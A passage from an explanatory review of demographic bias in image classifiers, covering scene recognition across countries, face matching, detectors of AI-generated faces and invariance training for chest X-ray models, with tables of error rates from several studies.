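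Meister and colleagues say that a cue such as average colour need not lead to unequal performance, and they did not measure whether classifiers trained for other tasks use it. A classifier might learn to use it if its label were also related to sex, as blond hair is in CelebA.

### Photographs of homes

Some gaps that look similar may have little to do with non-semantic cues. *Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on 1,193 photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms in 54 countries. The photographs, which have no people in them, came from Dollar Street, a project that documents how families live at different incomes. The table shows results for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about pictures, by the country's level on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education.

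| Country's development level | Correct answers | Vague answers, such as "room" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 37% |
| Medium | 56% | 34% |
| High | 79% | 15% |
| Very high | 91% | 5% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 48 points, far larger than most gaps in photographs of faces. Vague answers seem to explain much of it. If the researchers counted vague answers as wrong, 68% of the model's specific answers were right in the least developed countries and 96% in the most developed, a gap of 28 points. Greene and colleagues suggest that the model either gives vague answers when it is unsure or follows a policy of avoiding offensive labels. Older networks, which had to choose from a fixed list, often included labels such as "slum" or "jail cell" among their top five guesses.

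Greene and colleagues did not estimate how much of the gap comes from differences in the objects shown. A classifier trained on few pictures of open fires may fail to recognize a kitchen that has one instead of a fitted oven, however good the photograph is. Poorer homes may also be darker, and the photographs of them less sharp.

On a second set of photographs, from the rental site Airbnb, GPT-4V was right 79% of the time in the least developed countries and 82% of the time in the most developed, a difference that could be due to chance. Hosts who want to attract guests probably have more similar furniture and also take better pictures, so either could explain the smaller gap. Within the United States, accuracy on Airbnb photographs still ranged from 80% in poorer counties to 91% in richer ones.

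### Matching two faces

Face recognition is a different task from classification. A classifier assigns one picture to a category, while a face matcher calculates how similar the faces in two pictures are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Its errors are false matches, where it matches pictures of two different people, and false non-matches, where it fails to match two pictures of the same person. A matcher can make more errors on one group for reasons that don't apply to a gender classifier, so results from one task are weak evidence about the other.

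The main source on matching is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that companies submit. Its first study of differences between groups, in 2019, used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from government databases. NIST's web page *FRTE Demographics*, which summarises later results, gives different explanations for the two kinds of error.

False non-matches depend strongly on picture quality. Underexposing dark-skinned people, overexposing fair-skinned people, or failing to adjust the camera for someone very tall or short can create a difference in error rates between groups. These are non-semantic cues that better photography can address. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. NIST attributes this to higher similarity scores for some groups, which can occur when the training data include too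 few people from those groups.

Small shifts in these scores can greatly increase false matches because matchers use very strict thresholds. To compare false matches, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall. If the scores follow a bell curve, raising one group's scores by half a standard deviation multiplies its false matches by about seven. At the threshold in the earlier disease example, the same shift would only double the false positives.

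In September 2026, the trade news site Biometric Update reported that the leading algorithms in NIST's 2026 results had changed but differences between groups persisted (Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

NIST also tests programs that estimate a person's age from a single photograph, a task closer to classification. The differences between demographic groups have been falling among newer algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The best algorithm still depends on the demographic group, the age threshold and the image resolution, as Singal (2026) reported in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*.

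## Do detectors of AI-generated faces err more on some groups?

A detector of AI-generated faces scores how likely each picture is to be fake. Unlike a disease classifier, it has to use non-semantic cues, because a generated face can look exactly like a photograph. It must find faint traces that the generator left in the pixels. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, contrast this with recognising a cow, where compressing the picture should make no difference. A detector goes wrong when it relies on features unrelated to generation, such as file format, resolution, resizing or skin texture.

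A false positive is a real person's photograph that the detector calls fake. *FairReL* (2026), a method for training fairer detectors, treats this as the harmful error because real faces far outnumber fakes in practice. Suppose a website checks a million photographs, 1% of them fake, with a detector that finds 99% of fakes and has a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%. It flags 9,900 fakes and 99,000 real photographs, so ten out of eleven flagged photographs are real. If one group's FPR is twice as high as another's, real photographs of its members are twice as likely to be flagged as fake.

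### The 2021 audit

In the first audit of this kind, *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, Trinh and Liu trained three networks on FaceForensics++, a collection of videos that includes many face swaps. They trained two of the networks twice, once with added blended pictures, which paste the face from one photograph onto another, and once without. They trained the third, Face X-ray, once, with the added pictures. They tested the detectors on real faces from two public collections, balanced by race, and on fakes made by blending the faces of people of the same sex and race, so that each fake clearly belonged to one group. The table shows FPRs for three of the five resulting detectors.

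| Group | Xception | Xception with blended pictures | Face X-ray with blended pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 27.6% | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| White women | 27.2% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| African men | 38.2% | 9.4% | 12.7% |
| African women | 40.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% |
| Asian men | 30.4% | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| Asian women | 28.7% | 22.4% | 18.9% |
| Indian men | 32.1% | 7.4% | 16.3% |
| Indian women | 31.0% | 13.5% | 16.3% |

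Training on blended pictures lowered Xception's FPR for every group, but much less for Asian women than for Asian men. The network and test photographs were the same in both columns, so the difference must come from the training pictures and the threshold, which Trinh and Liu chose separately for each detector. All three detectors trained on blended pictures had their highest FPR on Asian women. They also missed the largest share of fakes among African men, between 14% and 54%.

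Trinh and Liu suspect that the bias comes from how the blending software pairs faces. The software matches faces with similar proportions, and in 65% of the blended pictures the two people differed in sex or race. Of the Asian women's faces it pasted, 35% went onto White women and 21% onto other Asian women. A network might therefore learn to associate Asian features with fakes, but only if Asian women's faces were more common among the fakes than among the real pictures, or if mismatched pairs left stronger traces. Trinh and Liu tested neither possibility and write that they could not pinpoint the source of the bias.

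### A million labelled faces

*AI-Face* (Lin, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger test, with 1,245,660 fake faces from 37 generation methods and 400,885 real faces from six public collections. Software estimated skin tone, and also sex and age where a collection lacked those labels. The researchers trained 12 detectors on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. The table shows FPRs for five. Xception and EfficientNet-B4 are ordinary CNNs, UCF is designed to learn traces that different generators share, UnivFD adds one trained layer to the image-and-text model CLIP, and PG-FDD uses training meant to even out errors.

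| Real faces of | Xception | EfficientNet-B4 | UCF | UnivFD | PG-FDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 11.1% | 17.6% | 11.3% | 16.5% | 9.5% |
| Women | 15.1% | 23.0% | 16.4% | 21.0% | 12.7% |
| People with light skin | 18.4% | 21.3% | 26.2% | 20.1% | 15.3% |
| People with medium skin | 14.7% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| People with dark skin | 9.5% | 25.5% | 8.9% | 17.6% | 8.8% |
| Children under 15 | 36.8% | 16.1% | 55.9% | 19.9% | 22.8% |
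| Adults aged 25 to 44 | 9.0% | 19.8% | 8.4% | 16.7% | 8.0% |

All 12 detectors flagged real women as fake more often than real men, by 3 to 6 percentage points. Eleven flagged light-skinned people most often and dark-skinned people least often. Ten flagged children more often than any other age group, and UCF flagged more than half of the real children. EfficientNet-B4 showed the opposite pattern for skin tone and children, although it was trained on the same images. The direction of a gap therefore depends on the network as well as the data.

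A detector with a small gap between groups can also label many real faces as fake. UnivFD had the smallest skin-tone gap, but it labeled 18.6% of all real faces as fake. The competition entries that labeled everything as fake were the extreme case, since they misclassified every real face in every group.

Lin and colleagues attribute the high rates for light skin and for children to scarcity, since fewer than 1% of the images have one of the three lightest tones. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because 11 detectors had a lower FPR on dark skin than on medium skin, even though medium tones are by far the most common. More training data didn't reliably narrow the gaps, and for two detectors, including UCF, the gaps widened as the training set approached its full size.

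In ten of the detectors, dark-skinned people had both the lowest FPR and the highest FNR, which is the pattern that shifted scores produce. One possible cause is the mix of real and fake faces. The published error rates and accuracies imply that about 70% of the dark-skinned faces in the test set were fake, compared with 78% of the light and medium ones. If the training set had the same mix, a detector that could recognise skin tone would make fewer errors by scoring dark-skinned faces as slightly more likely to be real. The mix can't explain the result for children, whose share of fakes was about the same as adults'.

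### What the skin-tone labels measure

The software estimated skin tone by grouping the skin pixels in each picture into three clusters by colour and matching the largest cluster to the nearest of ten reference shades. A bright photograph therefore gets a lighter label than a dim one of the same person.

The labels suggest that this happened often. One of the six sources of real faces is FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits. About 70% of the people in it are White, according to *Beyond Generation* (2026), which is roughly 49,000 people. But the software labelled only about 16,000 of the 1.65 million images in the whole dataset as light, so it must have labelled most White people in FFHQ as medium or dark. The "light" group probably consists largely of pale people in brightly exposed photographs, so exposure may partly explain its high FPR.

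The group is also small. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 713 real light-skinned faces, which would give Xception's 18.4% a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. The margin would be wider if several of those pictures show the same person.

### Is skin texture the wrong trace?

Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, argue that detectors mistake skin texture for a sign of forgery. They tested ten of the detectors that Lin and colleagues released and got nearly the same results. They then made heat maps for three of those detectors and for their own. On real faces, the pixels that influenced EfficientNet-B4 and DAG-FDD were spread over the skin.

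This is weak evidence for a cause of unequal errors. The figure shows one image per group, and heat maps can't separate skin texture from brightness or grain in the same place. The pattern was also similar in every group, so it doesn't explain why detectors err more on some groups. Ezeakunne and colleagues write that dark-skinned people had the highest FPRs, but this holds only for EfficientNet-B4. The 22.8% they cite for DAG-FDD is the rate for light-skinned women in Lin and colleagues' results.

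They also tested how well a probe could predict a person's combination of sex and skin tone from each detector's features. The probe was right 55% of the time for EfficientNet-B4 and 22% for PG-FDD, compared with 17% for always guessing the largest group. It was right 41% of the time for their own detector, trained to even out errors, yet that detector had a much smaller error gap than PG-FDD. As with X-rays, how well a network encodes a group is a poor guide to its error gap.

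A version of the texture idea fits some of the results better. Lin and colleagues found that many generators produce overly smooth images, with most of the energy in the low frequencies. A detector might therefore mistake real faces with little visible texture for generated ones. These could include children, women whose make-up or retouching hides fine detail, and pale people in overexposed pictures. People over 65 have more lines in their skin, so smoothness alone would predict the lowest FPR for them, but Xception flagged 20.4% of them, compared with 9.0% of adults aged 25 to 44. Smoothness could contribute, but something else must affect older people.

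### A study that found no gap

In *Bias-free?*, Panda, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that modern detectors are fair across ethnicity, sex and age. They tested several existing versions of leading detectors, each trained on different data, without retraining them. The test images were faces from recent generators and real faces from balanced collections. Accuracy and precision varied only slightly by ethnicity, sex and age.

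The disagreement may come partly from the measures used, because accuracy can hide a gap in false positives. In AI-Face, Xception's accuracy was 96.0% for dark-skinned people and 95.2% for light-skinned people, but its FPR was 9.5% for one group and 18.4% for the other. In 2021, Xception with blended pictures made errors on 9.8% of men's pictures and 9.9% of women's, but its FPR was 7.7% for men and 14.0% for women. Panda and colleagues' result would be much more informative with an FPR for each group.

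The test images differ too. Balanced collections of real faces remove some of the differences in who supplied the photographs, and those differences may have produced the gaps in AI-Face. But balance alone doesn't guarantee equal results. *Thinking Racial Bias in Fair Forgery Detection* (2024) introduced a racially balanced set of real and forged faces and reported racial bias in publicly available detectors. The direction of the bias also varies. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading systems did worse on darker skin.

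The most consistent finding is that women had higher FPRs than men, which was true for all 12 AI-Face detectors. In three of the five 2021 detectors, it also held within every racial group. But the size of the gap depends on the test set. Lin and colleagues also tested their detectors on Casual Conversations v2, a collection of real faces whose subjects reported their own gender. Because every face is real, accuracy on this set is 100% minus the FPR. The accuracy gap between genders ranged from 0.6 points for one detector to 7.6 for UnivFD, which had seemed comparatively fair on AI-Face.

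### How a detector learns the file format

A developer usually collects real photographs from one place and generated images from another, so the two sets also differ in ways unrelated to whether an image is generated. For example, websites tend to store photographs as compressed JPEG files, while researchers often save generated images without compression. A detector that learns to tell the sets apart by compression will classify uncompressed photographs as fake, and anyone can evade it by saving a generated image as a JPEG.

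Ricker and colleagues describe earlier work that found this problem in widely used training sets. In one case, the real photographs came from ImageNet and the generated ones from GenImage. The two sets differed in format and size, and detectors learned those differences instead of traces of generation. Compressing the generated images too made the detectors more reliable on new data.

Resolution causes a similar problem because networks take pictures of a fixed size. Suppose the real photographs are 200 pixels wide, the generated ones are 1,000 pixels wide, and the network needs 300. The software enlarges every real picture, which blurs it slightly, and shrinks every generated one, which leaves different traces. The network can then learn to tell enlarged pictures from shrunken ones. If a real photograph comes from a high-resolution camera, the software shrinks it too, and the network could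 mistake it for a generated one.

### Separating bias from lost evidence

Compression can also reduce the accuracy of a detector that has learned no misleading cues, because it destroys traces left by image generation. Researchers usually test for both problems at once by compressing all the test images and measuring how far accuracy falls. BIAS-ID uses the detector's scores to separate the two problems in four steps.

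1. Score an image from 0 (real) to 1 (generated). Then change only one property, for example by saving the image as a JPEG at quality 80, and score it again. The score shift is the new score minus the old one.
2. Average the shifts separately for real and generated images.
3. Compare the two averages. If both are near zero, the change doesn't matter to the detector. If real images move up and generated ones move down by the same amount, the detector has become less certain but doesn't favour either answer. If the averages don't cancel, the change pushes the detector towards one answer, which Ricker and colleagues call bias.
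4. Repeat this at several strengths. At each strength, add the two averages and drop the sign, then average the results. This gives the aggregated transformation sensitivity (ATS), which runs from 0 to 2.

Ricker and colleagues checked the method on detectors with a known fault. They trained the same CLIP-based classifier three times on 800 real photographs and 800 matching generated images, changing only the compression each time.

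| Training images | Shift on real images | Shift on generated images | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random compression for both | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Only generated images compressed | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

The last two detectors learned opposite rules. The usual test, which compresses real and generated images equally, gave very similar accuracy for both and would not have revealed the difference.

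A weakness of the method is that a detector may not become uncertain when it loses the evidence it relies on. Some detectors may classify an image as real whenever they find no trace of generation. If compression erased those traces, such a detector's scores for generated images might fall from 0.9 to 0.1 while its scores for real images stayed at 0.1. The ATS would be 0.8, although the detector had never associated compression with real photographs. In that case, the shift on real images is the better guide because they have no traces of generation to lose, and it is also the shift that matters for false positives.

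### What BIAS-ID found in six detectors

Ricker and colleagues applied the method to six detectors published between 2023 and 2025. They used two pairs of datasets, each pairing real photographs with generated images that matched them in subject. One pair started from 1,000 uncompressed photographs, and the other from 2,163 photographs that cameras or phones may already have processed. The table shows the average shifts under JPEG compression for the first pair.

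| Detector | Shift on real images | Shift on generated images | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | +0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | +0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | +0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | +0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | +0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

AIDE's shifts are almost the same as those of the classifier that Ricker and colleagues deliberately trained on compressed real images and uncompressed generated ones. Saving real images as JPEGs, even at the highest quality, lowered AIDE's average score on them from 0.64 to 0.14. The real images in AIDE's training set came from ImageNet, so a difference in format between the real and generated training images is a likely cause. Ricker and colleagues suggest another cause, that AIDE relies on fine detail that JPEG removes. Compression raised AIDE's accuracy on this pair, so AIDE would have done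 well on a standard robustness test.

Other detectors were sensitive to other changes. Saving real photographs in WebP, another common web format, at quality 80 raised DRCT's average score on them from about 0.35 to 0.90, so it would classify most of them as fake. Doubling the size of real photographs raised SPAI's average score from 0.12 to 0.65. Converting generated images to grey lowered SPAI's average score from 0.87 to almost 0, so it would miss nearly all of them. Rotation affected all six detectors, and it affected real images slightly more than generated ones. The trends were mostly the same on the second pair, but B-Free, which JPEG affected least on the first pair, was more sensitive on the second. Every detector showed bias on at least one change.

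### From a wrong trace to a gap between groups

Suppose a detector labels a much larger share of WebP photographs than JPEG photographs as fake. As with the dark pictures in the earlier example, it will have a higher FPR on whichever group's photographs are more often WebP files, even though it treats all faces the same way. This happens only if WebP traces are associated with the "fake" label in the training images, the detector learns that association, and the traces are more common in one group's photographs.

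There is good evidence for the first two conditions. Researchers have found differences in format and size in standard training sets, and Ricker and colleagues showed experimentally that a difference in compression alone produces a biased detector. Their results for the six published detectors are also solid, but they tested on images of general scenes and did not compare groups of people.

The last condition is plausible but untested for these detectors. Groups can differ in their phones, photo-sharing apps and lighting, but none of the audits measured the format, resolution or exposure of each group's real photographs. *Beyond Generation* asserts that training data skewed by age, ethnicity or lighting directly raises false positives for under-represented groups, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred, rotated and recoloured their test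 images, and the gaps shrank for some detectors and grew for others. Because they made the same changes to every group's pictures, the experiment doesn't show what happens when the groups' photographs differ from the start.

The real faces in AI-Face come from six collections, and developers have often trained generators on the same collections. If most of the photographs of children came from one collection whose style the generators imitate closely, the collection would account for part of a high false positive rate for children. Comparing children with adults from the same collection would show how much of the difference in false positive rates is related to age.

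## Does training a classifier to ignore non-semantic changes reduce the bias?

If a classifier misses more illness in dark X-rays, a developer can lower the threshold for flagging illness in those images or retrain the classifier so that darkness stops affecting its score. Researchers call the second approach invariance training. Whether it narrows the gap in error rates between groups depends on how the cue caused the gap, and most studies of the method have not measured error rates for each group.

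### The semantic continuity constraint

Wu and colleagues proposed one of the clearest versions in 2020. They had noticed that a slight change in a picture's brightness, contrast, saturation or hue could move ResNet-50's output further than swapping the picture for a different one from the same category. They therefore added a term to the training loss:

total loss = usual loss + α × ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖²

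x is a training picture, x′ is an altered copy, and F(x) is the list of scores that the network gives the categories. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. If a picture gets the scores 3 and 1 and its darker copy gets 2 and 1.5, the term is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, whether or not either answer is right. The weight α sets how much this term counts. Wu and colleagues used 1, after finding that larger weights made the outputs steadier but slightly lowered accuracy.

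For a small alteration, the change in output is roughly the slope of the output along that alteration times the alteration's size. Let J be the table of slopes, which gives the change in each score per unit change in each pixel. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the patterns of pixel changes that the alterations make, and let c₁, c₂ and so on reflect how often and how strongly training uses each one. If training applies one alteration at a time, the average penalty is approximately

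c₁‖Jv₁‖² + c₂‖Jv₂‖² + …

Each term in the penalty is the squared slope along one pattern. The penalty has no term for a pattern that training never uses, so it does not directly train the network to ignore that pattern.

Suppose a classifier's score depends on two neighbouring pixels, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Brightening both pixels by c changes the score by c(w₁ + w₂), so penalising that change pushes w₁ + w₂ towards zero. Weights of 1 and −1 bring the penalty to zero, but the score is then the difference between the two pixels, which depends on grain and sharpness. The classifier ignores uniform brightness changes but could still use a scanner's smoothing filter as a shortcut.

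Wu and colleagues argue that the constraint makes a network rely less on individual pixels whatever alterations it uses. To first order, that is true only if the alterations change pixels individually. A typical ImageNet input contains about 150,000 numbers, so it can vary in that many independent directions, and their four colour and brightness changes cover roughly four of them around each picture. Insensitivity might spread to other changes, because a network uses the same weights for every picture and because sensitivity to compression spread to resizing in Stojnić and colleagues' experiment, but the constraint doesn't guarantee it.

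### What the constraint cost and changed

Wu and colleagues compared four ways of training a network on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Adversarial training, the third row in the table, trains the network on pictures that software has altered slightly to cause as much error as possible. "Under attack" means accuracy on test pictures altered in the same way.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 under attack | ImageNet | ImageNet under attack |
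|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.0% | 9.3% | 73.4% | 0.5% |
| With the constraint | 67.0% | 16.0% | 72.0% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial | 63.8% | 44.3% | 55.4% | 8.3% |
| Adversarial, with the constraint | 59.6% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 32.6% |

The constraint alone lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. On ImageNet, it barely helped against attacks, as the formula predicts, because attacks change pixels in patterns that brightness and colour adjustments don't cover. On CIFAR-100, it gave some protection against attacks. The constraint worked best against attacks when the altered copies were themselves attacks, but on ImageNet that combination lowered ordinary accuracy by 23 points.

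Wu and colleagues tested whether the constrained networks used more of a picture's meaning by destroying that meaning in three ways. They shifted the red and green layers so that the colours no longer lined up, scrambled the pixels in the centre, where most ImageNet objects are, or cut the picture into blocks and shuffled them. Accuracy fell faster in the constrained networks each time, and they conclude that these networks had relied less on texture and background. A network can also fail on such pictures because they look unlike anything it has seen, so this is moderate evidence at best.

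### The coloured digits

The same paper tested fairness on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with coloured backgrounds. In the training set 95% of the backgrounds were red and 5% blue, and in the test set the shares were reversed. The classifier got 96.01% of the test digits right with ordinary training and 97.54% with the constraint, which is 38% fewer errors.

The paper does not describe any link between background colour and digit. If there was none, colour could not help predict the label, and there was no shortcut to remove. The ordinary network did worse because it had seen few blue backgrounds, much as a hospital's classifier might do worse on images from a new scanner. Wu and colleagues give one accuracy for all the test digits instead of an error rate for each colour. Most of the gain must have come from blue pictures, which made up 95% of the test, so the gap between colours may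 have narrowed. But the scarcity of blue training images would have caused that gap, and the constraint included changes of hue, which are nearly the same as recolouring the background.

A better test would tie the cue to the label in one group only. Suppose the task is to say whether a digit is 5 or higher, and each picture belongs to group A or B, which the network never sees. Group A supplies 90% of the training pictures. In A, 90% of the high digits and 10% of the low ones have red backgrounds, while in B half of each do. The researchers would train the network four times from each of several random starts:

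- without a penalty
- with a penalty for responding to background colour
- with a penalty for responding to another property, such as contrast
- without a penalty, on data where colour and digit are unrelated in both groups

Researchers would then fix a threshold on separate pictures and report each group's false negative and false positive rates, along with the share of answers that change when software recolours the background. The contrast penalty would show whether training a classifier to ignore one property also makes it ignore another.

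The earlier numerical model gives a prediction for this design, which has the same set-up, with a smoothing filter that matched the diagnosis in group A only. In that model, the network added 0.91 to the score when the cue was present and subtracted 0.91 when it was absent. The table shows the predicted error rates if invariance training halves or removes that effect. Each group has one error rate because FPR and FNR are equal here.

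| Effect of the cue on the score | Errors, group A | Errors, group B | Gap | Errors, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.2% | 24.6% | 17.4 points | 8.9% |
| Half | 9.5% | 18.3% | 8.8 points | 10.4% |
| None | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 | 15.9% |

B's errors fall by more than a third, but A's more than double because the cue helped with A. Overall accuracy gets worse, so a developer who looked only at the average would reject the method. Removing the first half of the effect adds 1.5 points to overall error, and removing the second half adds another 5.5.

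Invariance training looks better when the cue only shifts one group's scores. In the darker-pictures example, halving the shift lowers group B's FNR from 30.9% to 22.7% and raises its FPR from 6.7% to 10.6%. The FNR gap with group A shrinks from 15.0 points to 6.8, and A's errors stay the same. Lotter's calibration by X-ray view can correct this kind of shift without retraining if the hospital knows which images are affected.

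### Lost detail and useful cues

Training for invariance can't recover information that an image never recorded. In the earlier example, group B's blurry scanner lowered ill people's average score from 2 to 1.2 and raised B's FNR to 42.1%. Suppose a developer penalises any difference in output between a sharp X-ray and a blurred copy. The network can reduce this penalty by learning signs of disease that survive the blur, which would help B, or by ignoring the fine detail that the blur destroys. In the second case, ill people in A would also average 1.2, and A's FNR would rise from 15.9% to 42.1%. This would be levelling down, because the gap would close without helping anyone in B.

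Training a classifier to ignore a "non-semantic" property can make it discard useful evidence. A penalty for responding to hue suits handwritten digits but would teach a skin classifier to ignore the colour of a mole. The problem is harder for a detector of AI-generated faces, because JPEG compression is a misleading cue and also erases traces of generation. Training the detector to give a fake image and its compressed copy the same score could stop it from treating compression as a sign of a real photograph, but it could also make it ignore every trace that compression removes. The developer has to decide before training which properties the task doesn't need.

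### Distorting the training images

Most developers already use a weaker form of invariance training called augmentation. They add altered copies of the training images with the original labels. This trains the network to classify each copy correctly but doesn't separately penalize it for giving two copies of the same image different scores.

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tested strong geometric distortions on 194,359 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They rotated images by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and bent them as a fisheye lens would. They also tried distorting only the test images, averaging a trained network's scores over twelve distorted copies of each. For every combination, they measured the difference in error rate between groups, averaged over ten findings.

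| Distortion applied to | Gap by race | Gap by age | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 points | 20.8 points | 2.7 points |
| Training images | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.1 |
| Test images | 4.7 | 18.1 | 2.3 |
| Both | 5.2 | 16.3 | 1.5 |

The paper's summary reports that distorting the training images reduced the gaps by 5%, 14% and 22%. These are relative figures, and for race the gap shrank by only 0.3 points. Its 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.0 points before and from 0.7 to 9.7 after, so the change is indistinguishable from zero. All nine changes in the table are improvements, but they are small compared with the gaps that remain. The average AUROC for the findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

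Wang and colleagues expected distortion to narrow the gaps by hiding demographic information, but their results suggest that this was not the main mechanism. Distortion did make race harder to recognise, lowering the AUROC for identifying Black patients from 0.954 to 0.826, but it hardly affected the AUROC for sex, which fell from 0.992 to 0.986. Yet the racial gap shrank least, and the gap between the sexes shrank by the largest proportion. Distortion may instead have made the networks less dependent on details of how the technician took the picture.

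The researchers also trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The gap in error rate between age groups fell from 27.3 to 12.8 points, and the gap between the sexes fell from 25.8 to 17.8. These are the largest improvements in the study but also the least certain, because the whole dataset has 272 people and the test set probably has about 55.

### Editing one property of an image

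Rotation and cropping don't change the cue that a developer may be worried about, but image generators now allow more precise alterations. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a generator that redraws a standing (PA) X-ray as the same patient would look in the AP view, and vice versa. They then created training sets in which the view predicted effusion. In the most extreme set, 81.0% of the PA images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of the AP images, which is the reverse of hospital practice.

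They trained classifiers on this set in four ways and counted how often a classifier's prediction changed when a second, separately trained generator changed the view. With only one generator, a classifier could do well on this test by learning that generator's quirks.

| Added to the training images | Answers that change with the view | AUROC | AUROC gap between views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.084 |
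| Duplicates of rare combinations | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.030 |
| Random cropping, rotation, colour changes and erasing | 65.5% | 0.714 | 0.036 |
| Copies with the view edited | 11.5% | 0.712 | 0.071 |

Ordinary augmentation did not reduce the classifier's reliance on the view, as the first-order argument suggests, because none of its alterations changes the view. Training on edited copies cut that reliance by four fifths and left AUROC about the same. But the gap between views fell only from 0.084 to 0.071, and the 0.084 had a standard deviation of 0.054 across repeated runs.

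This does not necessarily mean that the bias remained. The gap is a difference in AUROC, which doesn't change when all of one view's scores shift by the same amount, so the FNR and FPR for the two views could have been far apart before the treatment and close together after it. Differences in AUROC and in error rates don't always occur together in practice either. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* found a significant racial difference in FPR in all 117 of its chest X-ray models when it pooled the hospitals, with a median of 21 points, but a significant difference in AUROC in only 40. Researchers could run the missing test by repeating Xing and colleagues' design with a cue that is more common in one group of people and reporting error rates at a fixed threshold.

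Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, compared groups of people. They sampled CheXpert so that sex predicted effusion, trained generators on that sample, and used them to add images with the opposite link between sex and effusion. When 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women had an effusion, the classifier's AUROC on unskewed images was 0.818 without the added images and between 0.822 and 0.843 with them. When all the men were healthy and all the women had an effusion, the AUROC was 0.50 without the added images and only about 0.52 with them. A generator trained without images of healthy women can't reliably produce them, so editing software inherits some of the problem it is supposed to fix.

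They then tested classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and measured the AUROC gap between the best- and worst-served groups. The gap by sex barely shrank, from 0.021 to about 0.019 or 0.020, depending on the method. The gap by age, which the researchers hadn't tried to correct, shrank from 0.087 to between 0.052 and 0.077. The age gap shrank least with generators that modeled age and effusion as linked in both directions. When such a generator removed an effusion, it also tended to make the patient look younger, which strengthened the association between youth and health in the training data. An edit therefore has to leave other properties unchanged, even those that usually occur with the edited one.

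In Jung and colleagues' experiments on classifying blond hair, penalizing the network for responding to edits of apparent sex widened the error gap when the network could use hair length instead.

In a related technique, the network learns to give similar features to an image and a generated version that looks as if it came from another scanner, before it learns any diagnosis. According to the survey *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), this made classifiers more robust to changes of scanner, especially for scanners with few images, and reduced differences in performance between patient groups.

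### Making groups look alike inside the network

Rasal, Kori and Glocker (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning with Observational Grouping for CXR Classification*, compared images of different people, whereas the methods above compare two versions of one image. At each training step, they picked images with the same diagnosis from different groups, such as men and women or PA and AP X-ray views, and penalised the squared distance between the network's features for them. An extra term kept the features varied, because otherwise the network could satisfy the penalty by giving every image the same features.

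For enlarged hearts, AUROC rose in every comparison, for example from 0.871 to 0.910 on MIMIC-CXR with one network and a penalty on view. For effusion, it rose on CheXpert but fell slightly in several MIMIC-CXR comparisons. Part of the benefit may have come from the sampling, because the program chose diagnoses and groups equally often, while the ordinary classifiers saw them in their natural proportions. Rasal and colleagues did not report error rates or AUROCs by group, so their results show changes in accuracy but not whether the gap between groups narrowed.

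Making the features of different groups match has risks that editing a single image doesn't have. One version of the idea, discussed by Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, requires the features to have the same distribution in both groups regardless of diagnosis. The classifier must then call the same share of each group ill. Suppose 50% of A and 20% of B are ill. A classifier that diagnoses A perfectly calls 50% of A ill, so it must also call 50% of B ill, and at least 30 of every 100 people in B get a false alarm. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and Gordon that, under this requirement, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 30 percentage points here.

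Matching the groups' features separately for ill and healthy patients, as Rasal and colleagues did, avoids that problem and implies equal error rates. But the label "effusion" covers everything from a trace of fluid to enough to collapse a lung. If patients in B arrive later and have larger effusions, the network can match the groups only by giving mild cases in A the same features as severe cases in B. Two similar images may then get different scores because they come from different groups. Equal error rates are also guaranteed only on data like the training data. Petersen and colleagues conclude that such invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

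### Removing the cue before training

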